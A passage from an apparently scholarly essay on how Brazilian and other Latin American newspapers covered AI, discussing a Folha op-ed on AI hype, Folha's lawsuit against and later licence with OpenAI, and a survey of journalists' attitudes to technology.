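Five months earlier, on 11 April, Folha had published *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano* ("AI hype must not debase human thought"; Roque, 2026), a long attack on AI hype by Tatiana Roque, a historian of science, professor of mathematics at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and city councillor. The article does not discuss warnings of extinction, although its title alone could suggest that it treats them as hype.

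Roque started with a mechanical flute player that delighted Paris in 1738, when nobody thought it would surpass a living musician. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, which a machine passes if judges mistake its answers for a person's. He expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of thinking machines without expecting objections. Roque thinks this has happened because people stopped asking what thinking is. She calls the result "Turing's demon", the habit of judging our own intelligence by what a machine can do.

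Her main example was mathematics. AI had done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but she argued that it was solving problems set by other people, while professional mathematicians invent problems themselves. This argument depends on what AI could not do in April 2026, so it weakens as AI gains new abilities.

In the other part, Roque wrote that hype gets in the way of a frank conversation about AI's effects on work and natural resources, and that enchantment and concealment are "distractions" that weaken political action. Critics of the pause letter had made the same kind of argument, but she aimed hers at enthusiasm for AI. People who believe AI could cause human extinction could accept most of it. She even warned, in a passage about the Greek idea of hubris, that overconfidence can bring great catastrophes.

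The essay therefore fits none of the four treatments, and counting headlines that contain "hype" would misclassify it. It was also a guest writer's opinion, adapted from the introduction to her book, which was due out in June. Its appearance in Folha is consistent with the critical opinion pages of January 2024 but doesn't support a broader conclusion.

### Newspapers with a stake in the story

Folha was suing OpenAI when it published Roque. In August 2025 it had asked a court to stop the company from collecting and using its journalism without permission or payment, according to Folha's own report, recounted in *Entre o otimismo declarado e o ceticismo ambivalente* (Vasconcellos, 2025). The licence of May 2026 ended the case, so OpenAI was Folha's business partner by that September, when the newspaper ran the Reuters article.

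In March 2024 OpenAI had already announced an agreement with Prisa Media, the publisher of El País, to use its journalism in ChatGPT and to train models. The Financial Times, whose articles El Cronista translates, also has a deal with OpenAI.

Folha's opinion pages were already hostile to AI 19 months before the newspaper sued. It ran an essay against AI hype during the lawsuit and agreed a licence soon afterwards, and those dates could suggest that its business interests influenced its coverage. But after the licence, it still ran an article in which Reuters wrote that OpenAI was losing control of its systems.

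Rana Foroohar, a Financial Times columnist, also criticised her own employer's deal. Vasconcellos quotes her as writing that she was very sceptical that AI would seriously benefit anyone beyond the big technology companies in the short and medium term. One famous columnist is a weak test, because she risks little by annoying her publisher. A junior reporter might decide not to make one more call about OpenAI, and nobody outside the newsroom would know.

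Vasconcellos surveyed 230 Brazilian journalists in 2023 about digital technology in their work and found two clusters of opinion, one optimistic and one sceptical. Agreement averaged 3.53 with the optimistic statements and 3.33 with the sceptical ones. The optimistic answers were also more consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.70 against 0.50, so a journalist who worried about one effect of technology did not necessarily worry about another. Vasconcellos warns against extending the results beyond his sample. He asked about newsrooms and technology companies, and did not compare the answers with what the journalists wrote.

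None of the studies discussed here measures a newspaper's coverage of AI before and after a lawsuit or a licence, so any effect on coverage remains unproven. Folha would be a good case to study, because it went from no dispute to a lawsuit to a partnership in under a year. A researcher would need to exclude agency copy and compare the remaining articles with those of a newspaper that had no such deal, because events like those of September 2026 would make coverage more negative in both.
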